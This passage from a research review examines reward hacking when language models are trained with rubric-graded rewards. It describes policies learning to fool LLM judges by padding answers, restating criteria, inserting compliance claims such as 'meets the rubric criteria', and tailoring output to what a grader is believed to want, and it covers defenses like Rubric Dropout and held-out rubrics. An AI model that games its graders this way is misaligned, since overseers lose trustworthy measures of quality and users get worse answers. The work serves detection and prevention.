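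### Hard prompts and later takeovers

The policies learned to game the judge only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Gaming took hold in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of the 12 on easy ones. GRPO explains much of the difference. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of

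$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

A trick earns the largest advantage when honest attempts mostly fail. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers early in training, which gives an accepted trick an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, which reduces the advantage to about 0.7.

The first shortcut doesn't always last. In four runs, the policy first learned the more common of the two patterns, but in three of them the pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced it by step 300. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average answer. At first that average is low, so both patterns can grow, and the more common one collects rewards sooner. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches its acceptance rate. The other pattern can then grow only if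 it has a higher acceptance rate and the policy still produces it sometimes. In run A, the policy had stopped producing the other pattern, so the first shortcut remained.

The results come from one small policy, planted patterns and an all-or-nothing reward. With a rubric, a trick might earn 4 points out of 25, so predicting what a policy learns first would also require knowing how many points each trick earns. Lyu and colleagues could also make predictions only about patterns they had listed in advance.

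How often a policy cheats before training isn't enough to predict when cheating becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to start cheating in half their answers. The order of the tasks, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and chance all affected the timing. Their simulator learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset for new setups with a larger model to within 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, which shows how much repeated runs vary. Developers can also look for warning signs during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score from probing the policy crossed its warning level about 40 steps before sustained gaming began.

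### When the rubric never changes

The rubric can also make a shortcut easier to learn. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a criterion rewarded the same way at every step is a stable target. Many criteria are templates that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized". A policy can meet that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains, so training reinforces the habit across thousands of prompts.

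The team trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to HealthBench Hard. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. When the team trained on RubricHub's science prompts and tested on ResearchQA, the reference score fell by 21.5 points after its peak.

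If the training judge overscored every answer by the same amount, the two curves would be parallel, so a constant bias can't explain this divergence. The curves could still diverge if the reference judge became less reliable as the policy's style changed. But the answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests that quality did fall.

### Scoring a group on the same random criteria

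The team's remedy, Rubric Dropout, scores each training step on a random part of the rubric. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays in and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

At least three criteria are always kept. The criteria selected for a prompt change between steps, but all answers in a GRPO group share the same selection.

The fever rubric from earlier shows why the answers have to share one selection of criteria. The two-sentence answer meets only the criteria on urgent examination and ambulance signs, and the page-long answer meets all but urgent examination. Suppose the selected criteria are urgent examination (10 points), common causes (3) and taking a temperature (3). The two-sentence answer then scores 10/16, or 0.63, and the page-long answer scores 6/16, or 0.38. If each answer had its own selection, the judge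 might score the first only on causes, temperature-taking and feeding, where it gets 0, and the second only on criteria it meets, where it gets 1.00. Even two identical answers could receive different rewards by chance, and GRPO would treat that as a difference in quality.

Dropout doesn't change what the rubric favours on average. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the expected difference in points between two answers is $1-f$ times the original difference, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes that factor. Across many steps, the page-long answer therefore still leads by 15 points to 14. What dropout adds is noise. For answer $i$, the variance of its lead over the group, in points, is

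$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the answer's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. The noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so a trick that satisfies a single criterion should be harder to learn than a broad improvement. The team offers this only as an intuition. The formula applies equally to a criterion that matters, and in the fever example about three-quarters of the noise comes from the one about urgent examination.

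### How much dropout helps

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter results. "Late average" is the mean reference score over steps 400 to 600, and the reference judge determines which criteria count as wrongly credited.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: peak | Science: late average | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
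| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, in science by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, 18.0 with 30% dropped, and 21.5 without dropout. All three science runs peaked near step 200, so dropout seems to have slowed the decline without delaying its start.

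The best checkpoints with and without dropout score close to each other. In medicine, the best one without dropout was only 0.3 points below the best one with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can pay for a reference judge could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping the best checkpoint. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't check often, since it adds no calls to the judge. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left at each step.

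Putting more weight on selected criteria had the opposite effect. A simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, had a late average of 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The criteria on which answers differ may be the ones the policy is currently learning to game.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the copies that remain still reward the same habit. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears about half the time. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, which covered three model sizes and two subjects.

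Most of these comparisons use one run per setting. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which had two runs with each kind of dropout. The late averages were 26.2 and 23.1 with ordinary dropout, and 25.1 and 25.9 with Block Dropout. The reported gain of 2.8 compares the second run of each kind, but in the first pair ordinary dropout averaged 1.1 points higher. If runs of the larger model vary as much, the 2.0-point gain in medicine could be chance, but the 7.0-point gain in science is less likely to be.

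## Whether showing the policy the rubric increases gaming

In most experiments so far, the policy learned to game the score without ever seeing the rubric. Some newer methods show the criteria to the policy, or to a teacher model that the policy learns from, because this makes high-scoring answers easier to find. Showing the criteria could also help the policy write answers that appear to meet them but don't.

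### Who sees the rubric, and when

| Who sees the rubric | How it affects the policy |
|---|---|
| Only the judge | The policy learns from its rewards |
| The policy, in every training prompt | The policy reads the criteria while it writes |
| The policy, early in training only | The policy reads the criteria at first, then has to manage without them |
| A teacher that writes answers | The policy copies the teacher's answers |
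| A teacher that reads the policy's own answers | The policy learns which next word the teacher would prefer |

Real users don't supply a rubric, so a habit learned from reading one matters only if it survives when the rubric is gone.

A prompt can also reveal part of a rubric that the policy never sees. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and gave the rubric only to the judge. But in the example they print, five of the ten criteria restate requirements from the research goal, such as that the proposed system must be fully automated. Instruction-following rubrics also often repeat the user's request. A model that He and colleagues were training on such tasks began adding "all instructions are followed" to its answers.

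### Why it could go either way

A policy that can read the rubric can use wording it would otherwise have to discover. If the pH rubric asks for a mention that auto-ionization absorbs heat, the policy can copy the phrase into its answer without explaining anything. It can also learn to restate every criterion, a trick that works on any question. With a hidden rubric, the reward mostly reinforces habits that raise scores across many prompts, such as adding safety disclaimers.

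Suppose a training step uses 512 answers and the judge accepts half of all restated criteria. If the policy restates a criterion in one answer in 1,000 when the rubric is hidden, the exposure formula from the previous section gives about 0.3 wrong rewards per step. If showing the policy the rubric raised that rate to one answer in 20, the number would rise to about 13.

But the rubric also shows the policy what a good answer needs. A policy that reads the criterion about heat might work out the explanation, and tricks get a smaller advantage when honest answers succeed more often.

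Hiding the rubric may also do little to prevent gaming, because the policy can learn what the rubric rewards from the scores. Goel and colleagues' experiment supports this. Scores from the training judge, a frozen copy of the starting model (Qwen3-30B), rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped keeping pace. The policy's plans had begun to include superfluous details, which the team suspects were fooling the weaker judge. The training judge also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude found them less so.

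### With the rubric in every training prompt

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared shown and hidden rubrics directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on the other 500 and on two other medical benchmarks, the open-ended LLMEval-Med and the multiple-choice MedQA.

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
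|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric hidden | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Rubric in every training prompt | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Rubric shown, then withdrawn (RuscaRL) | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

A policy shown the rubric throughout training scored 15 points lower on HealthBench than one trained with the rubric hidden. The team believes the policy came to depend on the criteria and made less use of the question itself.

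This comparison measures scores rather than gaming, and the low score has two possible explanations. The policy may have learned to write good answers only when it can see the rubric, or it may have learned to restate the rubric. Either habit would produce a low score once the rubric was removed. Distinguishing them would require reading the answers the policy wrote while it could still see the rubric.

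Showing the rubric also didn't always do damage. When the team started from the base version of the same model, which has no instruction training, the MedQA score was 60.3 with the rubric shown throughout and 48.2 with it hidden.

### Showing the rubric, then withdrawing it

Zhou and colleagues' own method, RuscaRL, shows the rubric only early in training. It also shows different amounts of the rubric to the different answers in a GRPO group. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, the share of the criteria in the prompt is

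$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{G-i}{G-1} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. With the three pH criteria and a group of eight, the policy would start by writing two answers with all three criteria in view, two with two of them, two with one and two with none. In the main runs, $\alpha$ is 125 and $t_0$ is 0.2, so the second factor stays near 1 for the first sixth of training and is almost zero by the time a quarter has passed.

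The update then treats every answer as if the policy had written it from the question alone, which teaches the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric. This step was essential to the result, since two versions that kept the rubric in some or all of the calculation scored 44.8 and 45.7 on HealthBench, below ordinary training with a hidden rubric.

The same step could also teach the policy tricks for gaming the rubric. If the policy writes "This response explicitly states that pH varies with temperature" when it can see the rubric, and the answer scores well, the update makes the policy more likely to write that sentence when it sees only the question.

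RuscaRL also led the policy to write answers that it would rarely have produced before. On the test questions, 321 of its answers were more than twice as likely per token as before training, compared with 45 after training with a hidden rubric. The policy may have learned either good answers or shortcuts that it would seldom have found by itself.

#### Training on flawed rubrics

One of Zhou and colleagues' tests is more relevant to this question because it used deliberately damaged training rubrics. If seeing a flawed rubric helped a policy exploit the flaws, that policy's HealthBench score should fall further than the score of a policy trained on the same rubric without seeing it.

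| Training rubric | Rubric hidden | RuscaRL | Drop, hidden | Drop, RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 | – | – |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Rewards and penalties swapped | 4.3 | 8.2 | 47.7 | 48.2 |

RuscaRL kept its lead in every row, and the drops were similar except with contradictory criteria, where RuscaRL's was noticeably larger. This might be because a policy that can read the conflicting criteria could more easily write an answer that satisfies both. But the extra loss is under two points, and nobody checked the answers for hedging.

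This is some evidence that a bad rubric doesn't do much more harm when the policy sees it early. It is weak evidence about padding, because HealthBench's own criteria also reward answers that include more.

#### Appropriateness falls just as far

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to measuring gaming because it tested RuscaRL on the physician criteria held out of training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 for appropriateness.

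| Training | Appropriateness, average | Appropriateness, three runs | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric hidden | 26.0 | 24.3, 28.4, 25.1 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| RuscaRL | 26.7 | 24.6, 25.8, 29.5 | 32.1 | 11,900 |

The two methods are nearly the same. Both use the sum of the marks for separate criteria as the reward, and this reward led to the same padding whether or not the policy had seen the rubric.

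However, showing the policy the rubric early in training, as RuscaRL does, didn't raise coverage in this study either, although it had raised HealthBench scores in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own conversations, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained on RubricHub. If showing the rubric had little effect here, the equal appropriateness scores are weak evidence of what the method does when it works.

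*RISE-RL* (2026) reports two RuscaRL runs, one on writing with Qwen3-4B and one on chat with Qwen3-14B, in which the reward dropped abruptly after about 100 steps, when the method removed most of the rubric criteria from the prompt. The reward then rose again, but at the end of training it was still below its early level. The policies had evidently been relying on the criteria in the prompt. The reward curve can't show whether they had used them to write better answers or to match the judge's wording.

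### A teacher that sees the rubric

A developer can also show the rubric to a teacher but not to the policy. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways before starting reinforcement learning on science questions.

One was to copy the teacher's answers, the method that led to the compliance claims described earlier. In the other, on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answer, and at each point the teacher gave its probabilities for the next token. Training minimized the difference between the two models:

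$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the policy's answer so far, and $v$ one of the 256 next tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Only the teacher's probabilities, $p_T$, depend on the rubric. If the policy has written "The pH falls because auto-ionization", a teacher given the 9-point criterion should assign a high probability to "absorbs". The policy, with probabilities $p_\theta$, learns to continue that way without seeing the criterion.

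After reinforcement learning, the search for compliance claims flagged 75.2% of the copying policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. A teacher had seen the rubric in both cases, so that alone can't explain the difference.

#### The teacher's instructions

The teacher that wrote answers was told to "maximize the total score" without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. The policy that copied it still ended up writing that its response "meets the rubric criteria".

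When the team dropped the instruction to maximize the score, the copying policy still learned to game the rubric, but in a different way, by writing outlines instead of answers. The distilled policy rarely did this.

Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained compliance claims alongside real content, that the policy learned to make these claims by copying the answers, and that the judge then rewarded them. Distillation doesn't train the policy to reproduce complete teacher answers, so it may pass on fewer of these claims. This explanation is plausible, but the team doesn't report how often the teacher's answers contained them.

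Other differences could matter too. Policies that copied had less varied output when reinforcement learning began, which may have left them fewer ways to improve without gaming the rubric. The paper doesn't include the distillation teacher's instructions, so it isn't clear whether the teacher was told to maximize the score.

To isolate the effect of showing the rubric, the team would have needed to check for claims after training a policy to copy a teacher that hadn't seen it. They trained such policies and found that giving the teacher the rubric improved both methods' best scores on all three benchmarks, but they didn't continue those runs with reinforcement learning and look for gaming.

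Copying a teacher that had seen the rubric could still help. GPT-4o-mini graded the final models on science questions and gave no credit for shortcuts. The 7-billion-parameter policy that had copied the teacher before reinforcement learning scored 0.815, compared with 0.651 for one that had no teacher. Much of this gain may come from the teacher being a larger model. On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower with copying (0.526) than without a teacher (0.602).

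#### Other evidence on copying

Goel and colleagues also gave a model both the rubric and the original paper and had it write reference research plans. Claude, as the grader, judged that these plans met 24.1% of the criteria. Training a small policy to copy them lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%, while training it on rubric rewards raised its score to 29.7%.

The copying policy had learned the style of the reference plans, down to their first word, and had begun to miss requirements stated in the goal. It had picked up the style of a teacher's answers without their substance. This isn't rubric gaming, because the score fell, but training could reinforce that style if a lenient judge then rewarded it.

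Copying needn't have this effect. Imitating RubricHub's best-scoring answers raised appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, though no reinforcement learning followed.

#### Distillation without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, which Rezaei and colleagues published in June 2026, trains the policy without a judge's score, so the policy has no judge to fool during training. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, is given the rubric, and the policy learns to match the teacher's word choices.

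Answers can still get worse with this method. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of it and found that appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 41.7 and coverage from 26.6 to 25.6. Appropriateness fell much less than with rubric rewards, but coverage didn't improve. These runs also limited answers to 2,048 tokens rather than 8,192, so comparing them with the other methods isn't a fair test of distillation.

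### Acting on beliefs about the judge

A model can also aim at what it believes its grader wants without having seen a rubric. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader wanted.

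If the same thing happens in rubric training, hiding the rubric would withhold the judge's exact criteria from the policy, but it wouldn't stop the policy from tailoring its answers to the judge. Showing the rubric might then do more harm late in training, when the policy is more inclined to use it for this. That would favour RuscaRL's schedule, which removes the rubric early. No result here tests this directly, and the small policies in the rubric experiments may not form such beliefs at all.

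Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy might also learn about gaming from text unrelated to its own rubric. Other researchers have found that training a model on documents about reward hacking can change its later behaviour.

### What happens when students see the rubric

RuscaRL borrows its schedule from educational psychology, where "scaffolding" means giving learners support and withdrawing it as they improve. Teachers have long debated whether to share rubrics with students. In a 2007 study of education and training after secondary school, Harry Torrance warned that very explicit criteria can lead to "criteria compliance" in place of learning. Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson were more positive in a 2013 review of 21 studies, concluding that rubrics can improve students' work and help them regulate their own learning, depending on how teachers use them. Both findings fit the results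 with language models, but the analogy is limited because students usually have some idea of what an assignment is for and may care about it, while GRPO reinforces whatever scores well.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would separate the effect of the rubric's information from the effect of its exact wording, which the policy could copy. It would train policies from the same starting model on the same questions, with the same judge and rubrics, and vary only the training prompt.

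| Training prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Question only | How much gaming the reward produces by itself |
| Question and exact rubric | The effect of seeing both the requirements and their wording |
| Question and the same requirements in different words, without weights | The effect of knowing what is wanted |
| Question and a rubric for an unrelated question | The effect of knowing that a checklist will decide the score |

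If policies tailor their answers to the judge's wording, the judge should wrongly credit more criteria when policies see the exact rubric than when they see the reworded one. If showing the rubric helps mainly by providing information, both versions should improve the answers by about the same amount. If the policy learns the rubric through the reward anyway, all four policies should game it to a similar extent. Removing the extra text partway through half of the runs would show which behaviors persist without it.

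Researchers should test every policy with and without the rubric in the prompt. If a policy restates criteria only when it can read them, that is a problem for the training run but perhaps not for users. The main measures should be how often a stronger panel of judges rejects criteria that the training judge credited, and how well the policy scores on criteria kept out of training. The second measure is needed because a panel that uses the same rubric can't detect padding.

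A companion experiment would compare teachers that see the rubric with teachers that don't, using both copying and distillation and the same instructions. Counting compliance claims in the teacher's answers before the policy copies them would directly test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

Each condition would need several runs, because single runs could easily hide a modest effect or suggest one that isn't there. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness varied by about four points across three identical runs with a hidden rubric, and by about five with RuscaRL.

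A first step that needs no training would take much less compute. The starting model could answer a few hundred questions with each of the four prompts, and the panel could check which of the judge's credits were wrong. If there were many more wrong credits with the exact rubric than with the reworded one, the policy would already have something to exploit at the first step of training. A small difference would be less informative, since some tricks appear only after hundreds of steps.

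## Detecting gaming with held-out rubrics and blinded experts

The training score can't reveal gaming, because gaming raises it just as real improvement does. When a policy's score on the pH question rises from 0.61 to 1.00, the policy may have learned to explain why the pH changes, or it may have learned to write a vague sentence that the judge accepts. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score peaked at the final checkpoint or just before it. With the weak judge, the reference score had peaked much earlier, but the training score gave no reason to stop.

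To detect gaming, a developer has to score the same answers with a different method. Each method can expose some kinds of gaming but not others.

### What each check can expose

The table shows the two flawed pH answers from earlier, each scored in four ways. One adds a sentence about "the thermodynamics of auto-ionization", which doesn't meet the 9-point criterion. The other meets that criterion but adds the false claim that hot water turns acidic.

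| Scoring | Vague sentence | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Careless judge, training rubric | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Better judge, training rubric | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Better judge, 5 points off for calling hot water acidic | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Chemist without a rubric | Notices the missing explanation | Notices the mistake |

Regrading with a new judge but the same rubric reveals only judge error. This limit applies to the exploitation rate and to regrading that requires the judge to quote evidence. Finding the rubric gap in the second answer requires new criteria, or evaluators who read the answer without any criteria.

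If a developer replaces both the judge and the rubric and the score falls, either change could be the cause. Using the better judge with both rubrics isolates the effect of the rubric. Two rubrics can also differ in difficulty, so it is more useful to compare how much each score has changed since training began than to compare the scores themselves.

Experts who don't see the rubric can notice both problems, but their preference alone doesn't show whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. Researchers can find out by showing the experts the rubric afterwards and having them mark each criterion. If the experts mark a criterion as unmet and the judge credited it, that points to judge error. If they agree with the judge's marks and still prefer the other answer, the rubric probably leaves something out.

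### Building a held-out rubric

A held-out rubric is a set of criteria used to evaluate the policy but never to reward it. Holding out prompts isn't enough, because if the same model writes the rubrics for both the training and test prompts, a trick that earns points on one set will probably earn them on the other. A good test score then shows that the policy's habits carry over to new prompts, but not whether those habits are good.

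Three precautions make a held-out rubric more independent:

- **Different authors.** A language model that forgets to penalize false claims in the training rubrics will probably forget again in the test rubrics. The authors of the held-out rubric should know the subject and should write it before seeing the training rubric.
- **Different criteria.** The held-out rubric should test what the training rubric neglects, such as whether the claims are true, whether the important advice comes first, and whether anything in the answer could mislead the reader. One way to find such criteria is to ask experts why they would reject an answer.
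- **No shared templates.** If both rubrics award points for advice to see a doctor, a policy that adds this advice to every answer will do well on both. The same applies to stock criteria such as "well-organized".

To see the difference these precautions make, suppose two developers write held-out rubrics for the fever question. The first rubric follows the style of the training rubric, with 10 points for recommending an urgent examination and 10 more for listing common infections, explaining how to use a thermometer, and advising on fluids and clothing. The second gives 10 points for telling the parent in the first two sentences to have the baby examined now, 5 for not suggesting that waiting is safe, and 3 for including only what the parent needs tonight.

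| Answer | Training rubric | Similar held-out rubric | Different held-out rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, hospital now | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full page, watch the baby at home | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Full page, hospital in the ninth paragraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The similar rubric still ranks the buried instruction first. Its wording is new, but padding pays under it for the same reason as before.

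Overlap with the training data can also undermine a held-out test. For example, some of RubricHub's science questions come from ResearchQA, so a developer who trains on RubricHub and tests on ResearchQA should first remove the shared questions.

### Testing the rubric before relying on it

A developer can test a held-out rubric by giving it answers with known faults. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPRUBRIC* with rubrics for agents that search for sources and write research reports. They took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name, a date or a "not", while keeping the style and structure. They then checked whether a judge using the rubric scored the original above the corrupted copy.

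The team compared two kinds of rubric for the same questions. A model wrote one kind after searching for passages relevant to the question. The team's method produced the other kind by first collecting evidence on many subtopics, then writing the question and rubric together. Grading with the search-based rubrics missed 99 of the 750 corruptions, and grading with the evidence-first rubrics missed 46. Criteria tied to specific facts evidently make it easier for a judge to notice when those facts are wrong.

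This test covers only factual errors. A rubric could catch every altered date and still reward padding, so a developer worried about padding should also test padded answers, such as a long one with the key recommendation moved to the end.

Comparing a rubric with human judgments is another useful test, but the judgments have to be independent of the rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, and the explanations became a four-criterion rubric. Before training, the team checked that a judge using the rubric agreed with the experts' grades. This check can catch a badly worded criterion, but the grades came from the same examples as the explanations. If an important fault never appeared in those examples, both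 the rubric and the check would miss it.

### When a held-out rubric misses the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues took the first precaution with their medical policies. They trained the policies on rubrics written by models and tested them on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians.

It worked well as a check for judge error, since it revealed the late decline that the weak judge's own scores had hidden.

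The HealthBench scores didn't reveal the rubric gap. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench until step 350 and kept nearly all of that gain through the end of training. But frontier models comparing answers without a rubric rated this policy below the original model overall, both on the team's own test prompts and, by a smaller margin, on HealthBench's conversations.

This is probably because HealthBench also puts most of its weight on presence criteria, though less than the training rubrics do, so a policy that has learned to cover more points still gains from it. The experiment can't prove this, because the two sets of rubrics differ in other ways. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the physician-consensus criteria, which measure whether an answer suits the situation, fell sharply while ordinary HealthBench scores rose. A held-out rubric written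 by new authors apparently isn't enough to detect gaming if it uses the same kind of criteria.

### Judging without a rubric

Rubric-free judging avoids the work of writing criteria. A judge reads the question and two answers, usually one from before training and one from after, and picks the better answer or rates both.

Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three model families. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the ratings, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The judges rated each quality separately before giving an overall rating, and the instructions defined points on each scale. For example, an answer with one or two minor factual errors scores 5 out of 7 for correctness, and one with five or more false claims scores 1.

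In the separate ratings, completeness rose while correctness, relevance and conciseness fell, which is the pattern that padding would produce. A lower overall rating by itself could have meant that the judges disliked the new style.

The same check produced less severe results in science. With the strong judge, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, though it won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with the original model. With the weak judge, the rating fell by 1.65 points.

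Judges that work without a rubric also have biases that a policy can benefit from. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, tested their policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers without a rubric. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, about the same as the untrained model's 10.3, but its score on a test of whether answers follow instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. The team suspects that the comparison judge favored some of the habits the policy had learned.

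Judges can also disagree about whether training helped. Goel and colleagues gave three frontier models general instructions like those for human experts and asked them to compare research plans from before and after training. The rubric columns below show the share of criteria that Claude 4 Sonnet marked as met, and the other columns show how often each model preferred the trained policy's plan.

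| Research goals from | Claude with rubric, before | Claude with rubric, after | Claude prefers trained | GPT-5 prefers trained | Gemini 2.5 Pro prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints | 24.1% | 27.9% | 29.3% | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| Medical papers | 38.8% | 43.5% | 28.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |

With the rubric, Claude gave the trained policies higher marks, but without it, Claude preferred the original model's plans in about 70% of comparisons. This could indicate a rubric gap, but the other two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, preferred the trained policies, and Claude's preferences are doubtful evidence of what experts think. On machine learning goals, where the team had expert ratings, Claude agreed with the majority of experts only 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Gemini. No experts rated the plans for the other fields, so it is unclear which judge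 was right there.

A developer who plans to rely on rubric-free judges should compare their judgments with those of experts on a sample of the actual task. A panel of judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but it can't correct a preference they all share.

### Experts on research plans

In December 2025, Goel and colleagues published the larger of two recent expert comparisons. They recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans for 100 research goals. Three experts rated each pair of plans, with 45 minutes allotted per rating, or 225 hours in total.

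The experts saw the goal and two plans labelled A and B. They chose the better plan on five qualities, then scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student. They saw the rubric only after that, and were told not to change their earlier ratings. Experts who read the rubric first might have started grading by it.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of ratings, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89. The 70% is a share of individual ratings, although the abstract describes it as a share of research goals.

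The margin of error is about what 300 independent ratings would give, but three ratings of the same pair may not be independent. If the three experts always agreed, there would effectively be only 100 ratings and the margin would be about 9 points, though the result would still be well above 50%.

The experts didn't always agree, but they were unanimous on 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of those. If every rating were independent, with a 70% chance of favouring the trained model, about 37 goals would be unanimous and the trained model would win about 34 of them. The actual figures are close, so the smaller margin is probably reasonable. This also means that one expert's rating of one pair is a noisy measurement.

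This is good evidence that rubric training can produce answers that experts find more useful. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the team had chosen a checkpoint from before the gaming became visible. The experts rated the model from step 100, and Claude's scores began to lag behind the training judge's at about step 120. A study of gaming would also have the experts rate a later checkpoint, to see whether their preference falls while the training score continues to rise.

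The ratings of separate qualities do contain a warning.

| Quality | Experts preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Better predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The plans had become more thorough but also harder to carry out. On this quality the experts sided with Claude against the training judge.

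### What 30 pairs can show

Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with stricter controls. For each of 30 questions, they collected one report from their own model, DeepRubric-8B, and one from DR Tulu-8B, an earlier research agent of the same size. They removed the systems' names and balanced the order so that neither system's reports usually came first. Three evaluators with research experience rated each pair, and the majority decided the result.

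A sign test shows how much such a result can establish. If the two systems were equally good, each pair with a winner would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that one system would win at least $w$ of $n$ such pairs, counting a lead by either system, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-n}$$

for any $w$ above half of $n$. By convention, researchers treat a result as unlikely to be chance if $p$ is below 0.05. With 30 pairs and no ties, 21 wins give a $p$ of 0.043 and 20 wins give 0.099, so a system needs at least 21.

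Ties make this harder, because they leave fewer pairs to count. The last two columns here apply the test to the results.

| Quality | DeepRubric wins | Ties | DR Tulu wins | Wins needed | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | 15 | 8 | 7 | 17 of 22 | 0.13 |
| Citations | 11 | 12 | 7 | 14 of 18 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 of 20 | 0.50 |

None of the three results rules out chance. If the two systems were equally good, the overall split would still be at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. Zhu and colleagues reasonably call the comparison a directional check on their automatic scores, not an estimate of how much better their system is.

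An inconclusive result from 30 pairs doesn't show that two systems are equal, because a study that small can miss a real preference. If evaluators truly preferred one system 70% of the time and there were no ties, that system would reach the 21 wins needed for a conclusive result in only about 59% of such studies, or about 18% if the true rate were 60%. An 80% chance of detecting the preference requires roughly 50 pairs with a winner if the true rate is 70%, and nearly 200 if it is 60%.

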